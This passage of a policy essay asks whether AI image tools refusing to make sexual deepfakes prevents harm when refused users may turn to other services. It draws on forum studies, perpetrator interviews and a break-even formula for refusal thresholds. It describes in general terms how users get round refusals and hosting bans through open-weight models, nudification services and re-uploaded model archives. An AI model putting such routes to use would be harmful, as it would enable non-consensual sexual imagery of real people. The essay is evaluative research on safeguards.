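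Removing these models after release doesn't work well. Cui and colleagues found that nearly all the sexual models people shared on the board came from one archive. Other sites had deleted 63 per cent of them at least once, but people could still download them.

In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that one company's precautions achieve nothing if unsafe tools are already in circulation. They reject it partly because it ignores the value of reducing harm even when nobody can eliminate it.

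The alternatives are also less convenient than the objection implies. Running a model at home takes a suitable computer and some patience, and people who ask strangers for help often get none. On another board of the same site, Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 requests for images and found visible replies fulfilling only 62 of them, or 0.4 per cent. The true rate is probably higher, because the software they used to classify posts by text often missed labels.

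Commercial services are easier to use, but they depend on mainstream companies. In the audit of 85 websites, 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. If those companies withdrew, a refused user would have fewer alternatives. Each company that refuses therefore reduces displacement and makes the others' refusals more effective.

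### A law, a closure and three forums

The main evidence for displacement comes from Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, who studied three forums from November 2024 to September 2025. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A week later, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes closed because a service provider had dropped it. If the Act or the closure had deterred people, activity on other forums might have fallen.

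The researchers used synthetic control to estimate what would have happened otherwise. For each forum, they combined other categories of sexual content into a weighted average that had followed the same path as the deepfake category before April. The estimated effect is the gap between the deepfake category and this average afterwards. They then repeated the calculation, treating each of the other categories in turn as the affected one, to see how often a gap that large appears by chance.

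| Forum and category | Extra posts per week | Rank among all categories tested |
|---|---|---|
| Forum A, deepfakes | 737 | 1st of 27 |
| Forum B, "AI-generated" | 103 | 1st of 51 |
| Forum B, "fakes" | 17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Forum B, "celebrities" | 65 fewer | 8th of 48 |
| Message board, requests | 3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Activity did not collapse. Of 1,000 sampled opening posts on the message board, 86.1 per cent were requests for NSII, so most of the increase there probably concerned real people. The "AI-generated" category on Forum B is weaker evidence because it can include invented people.

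The study's design can't show that the law failed. The vote and the closure came too close together to separate their effects, and a British deadline for online platforms had passed in March, around the time Forum A began to diverge. The message board had also been offline for 11 days in April. More importantly, the law had hardly begun to operate. Its criminal provisions took effect three weeks after the vote, and the removal duty only after the study had ended.

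The increase also may not have been displacement. The comparison categories contained ordinary pornography, so they would not reflect an improvement in AI tools. Kamachee and colleagues say that video generators made the kind of leap in 2025 that image generators had made in 2022. That could have raised activity in the deepfake categories even without a law or a closure. The closed site had averaged only about 130 posts a week over seven years, so its former users alone probably don't explain an extra 737 on Forum A.

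The study followed forums, not the people who had used the closed site. The surviving forums would have grown even if nine in ten of those users had given up and the rest had moved. People who post on such forums are also probably more committed than the average person who asks a mainstream assistant for one picture.

Umbach and colleagues make a different argument against the law, which is that people in countries with specific legislation still reported making these images. This shows that the laws don't prevent all abuse, but they may still prevent some.

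### How committed are the people who make them?

Flynn and colleagues interviewed ten perpetrators, who often described starting with little thought. Luca searched on Google, chose a website and uploaded a picture. Danica said that she and others had "played around" with an app, and Louis called what he did "a bit of banter". The researchers call this "digital drift", in which easy-to-use tools lower the psychological barrier to abuse. They argue for prevention when someone is about to make an image.

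Malik's account best supports the idea that a refusal could make someone stop and think. He said he didn't worry about what he was doing until he went home and had to think about it, and a refusal might have made him think earlier. But Luca's account suggests that a refusal could cause only a very short delay, since the tool he used could be found with one search.

Someone who acts on impulse may still be hard to stop. Jesse called his behaviour "really impulsive", but he was furious with a former partner and spread fakes of her through WhatsApp groups, including one her daughter was in. He also had access to several paid tools through a friend. Eugene, who wanted revenge on a former boyfriend, set up false profiles on three dating apps and avoided pictures that could be traced to him. One refusal would probably not have stopped either man.

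In their 2025 paper on the same interviews, Flynn and colleagues report that seven of the ten had also abused real intimate images. A refusal might have led those seven to a different form of abuse. None of the ten had faced legal consequences. All ten agreed to talk about what they had done, so their motives may not be typical.

A much larger survey also suggests that many people make these images casually. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, describes research by Rebecca Umbach and others that appears to use the same survey of 7,231 adults as Henry and colleagues' study of attitudes. Overall, 3.2 per cent said they had created, shared or threatened to share sexual deepfakes without permission. The rates were 6.1 per cent in Britain, 3.5 per cent in Australia and 2.6 per cent in the United States. The samples were about equal in size, so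 the overall figure is probably lower than the simple average of 4.1 per cent because it was weighted by population.

People most often created the images to experiment with the technology or to show off, and most often shared them for fun or as a joke. But 22 per cent of creators wanted to destroy the target's reputation, and 12 per cent did it for money. Among sharers, the figures were 26 and 20 per cent. The most frequent targets were current or former sexual partners.

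These answers may make the behaviour sound more innocent than it was, since "a joke" is easier to admit to than revenge. Careless answers could also account for a noticeable part of a rate as low as 3.2 per cent. Still, the survey and the interviews both suggest that a substantial share of makers are not very determined to target a particular victim.

### Does friction work?

A refusal restores some of the steps that a built-in editor had removed. The user has to find another service, judge whether it is safe, upload the photograph again and perhaps pay. Someone curious about what the technology can do may lose interest at any of these steps, but a blackmailer who expects to make money won't, and will know which tool to use next time.

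Refusal can prevent a smaller share of the harm than of the images. Suppose a system refuses 100 abusive users, 60 casual and 40 committed, who each want to make one image. If half of the casual users give up and everyone else succeeds elsewhere, refusal stops 30 per cent of the images. But if an image made by a committed user does four times as much harm as one made by a casual user, refusal prevents only about 14 per cent of the harm.

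No published study seems to have followed users after an image editor refused them. The closest evidence concerns other obstacles:

- **Warnings.** *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examines a notice that one platform puts on some requests involving real people, which says that only non-sexual images are allowed. The researchers measured how often the notice appeared, not whether it changed what anybody did.
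- **Rewards.** One nudification service changed its terms in October 2025 so that it could cancel users' free credits. Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of it then fell sharply, and that some users moved to other services. Fewer advertisements might mean fewer new customers, but the study did not count images.
- **Hosting bans.** In May 2025, a large model-sharing site banned models designed to imitate real people. Kamachee and colleagues report that users saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to another site. Medeiros and colleagues also saw a brief rise in posts about such resources in July and August. Their data start in June, after the ban, so they have no earlier level to compare it with.
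- **Closures.** The deepfake site that closed in 2025 had itself opened a week after Reddit banned a deepfake community, according to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro. They also cite mixed results from research on other bans, some of which reduced activity on the original platform while others moved it.

Kamachee and colleagues compare three generations of one open-weight image generator. The developer filtered sexual pictures out of the training data for the second generation only. On a popular model-sharing site, searches for sexual content returned at least 179,000 results for the first generation, 128 for the second and at least 300,000 for the third. The second generation was less popular overall, but people also adapted it for sexual content much less often relative to its other uses.

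This shows that a developer can make its own model far less useful for abuse, but not that total abuse fell. Anyone who disliked the model's second generation could keep using the first, and the result would look the same if every user had moved to another model.

### Adding displacement to the calculation

Let d be the share of refused abusive users who get the same image elsewhere. Refusing then prevents only (1 − d)H of harm on average, so the refusal threshold becomes

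p > B / (B + (1 − d)H)

In the earlier comparison of two checks, the stricter one stopped 120 additional abusive requests and had a break-even ratio of about 65. If half of the 120 users who made those requests succeed elsewhere, the stricter check prevents only 60 images, and its break-even ratio rises to about 130.

| Refused abusers who succeed elsewhere | Break-even ratio for the stricter check | Refusal threshold for a realistic nude (H = 99B) | Refusal threshold for swimwear (H = 19B) |
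|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 1% | 5% |
| 25% | 86 | 1.3% | 6.6% |
| 50% | 129 | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 75% | 259 | 3.9% | 17% |
| 90% | 647 | 9.2% | 34% |

If H is 99B, the stricter check is worthwhile only if fewer than about 35 per cent of refused abusers succeed elsewhere. How strict a borderline check should be can therefore depend on displacement, but displacement matters much less for obvious abuse. If a request for a realistic nude has a 50 per cent chance of being abusive, the system should refuse unless about 99 per cent of refused abusers get the image anyway.

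Legitimate users can also go elsewhere, so refusing them does them less harm. If that halves B as well, the break-even ratio returns to about 65. An estimate of B based on a few minutes of lost time already includes this effect, so reducing it again would count the effect twice.

The formula also assumes that the replacement does the same harm as the refused image. It could do less if a user who can no longer get a public reply from Grok makes the picture in private and keeps it to himself. It could do more if a man who is refused a swimwear edit turns to a nudification service and makes a nude instead. On the assumed figures, refusing swimwear edits would do more harm than good if over 19 per cent of refused abusers made a nude they would not otherwise have made. But complying might also encourage some users to go further, as the idea of digital drift suggests, so refusal could lead to either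 more nudes or fewer.

People who think consent should decide the matter will object to including displacement in the formula at all. A shopkeeper who sells a knife to someone who has announced a stabbing isn't excused because the shop next door would have sold one. This is a good reason to keep refusing sexual edits that clearly lack consent, whatever the value of d. Displacement is more relevant to requests where consent is uncertain.

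### How to find the true share

The cheapest start would be a survey asking people who admit to making such images whether a tool had ever refused them, and what they did next. A sample like the one of 7,231 adults would include roughly 230 of these people. If tools had refused a third of them, the estimate of d would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, before allowing for dishonest answers.

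Records of behaviour would be more reliable. A developer could introduce a stricter rule in some countries before others, and researchers could compare visits to nudification sites between the two groups of countries. Google could count sign-ins to the sites that use its accounts, without identifying anybody. These measures would miss people who run models at home, and a visit doesn't prove that somebody made an image.

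A developer could also randomly vary what users see after a refusal, such as a plain message, a warning about the law or a short delay before the next attempt. The service would still refuse every abusive request, so the experiment would not require making any abusive images. This experiment alone would show only whether users try again on the same service. To find out whether they go elsewhere, researchers could recruit volunteers who already share their browsing history for research. About 100 refused abusers would be enough to estimate d to within 10 percentage points, but finding that many would take a very large panel, and people who plan to make such images may be the least willing to join one.
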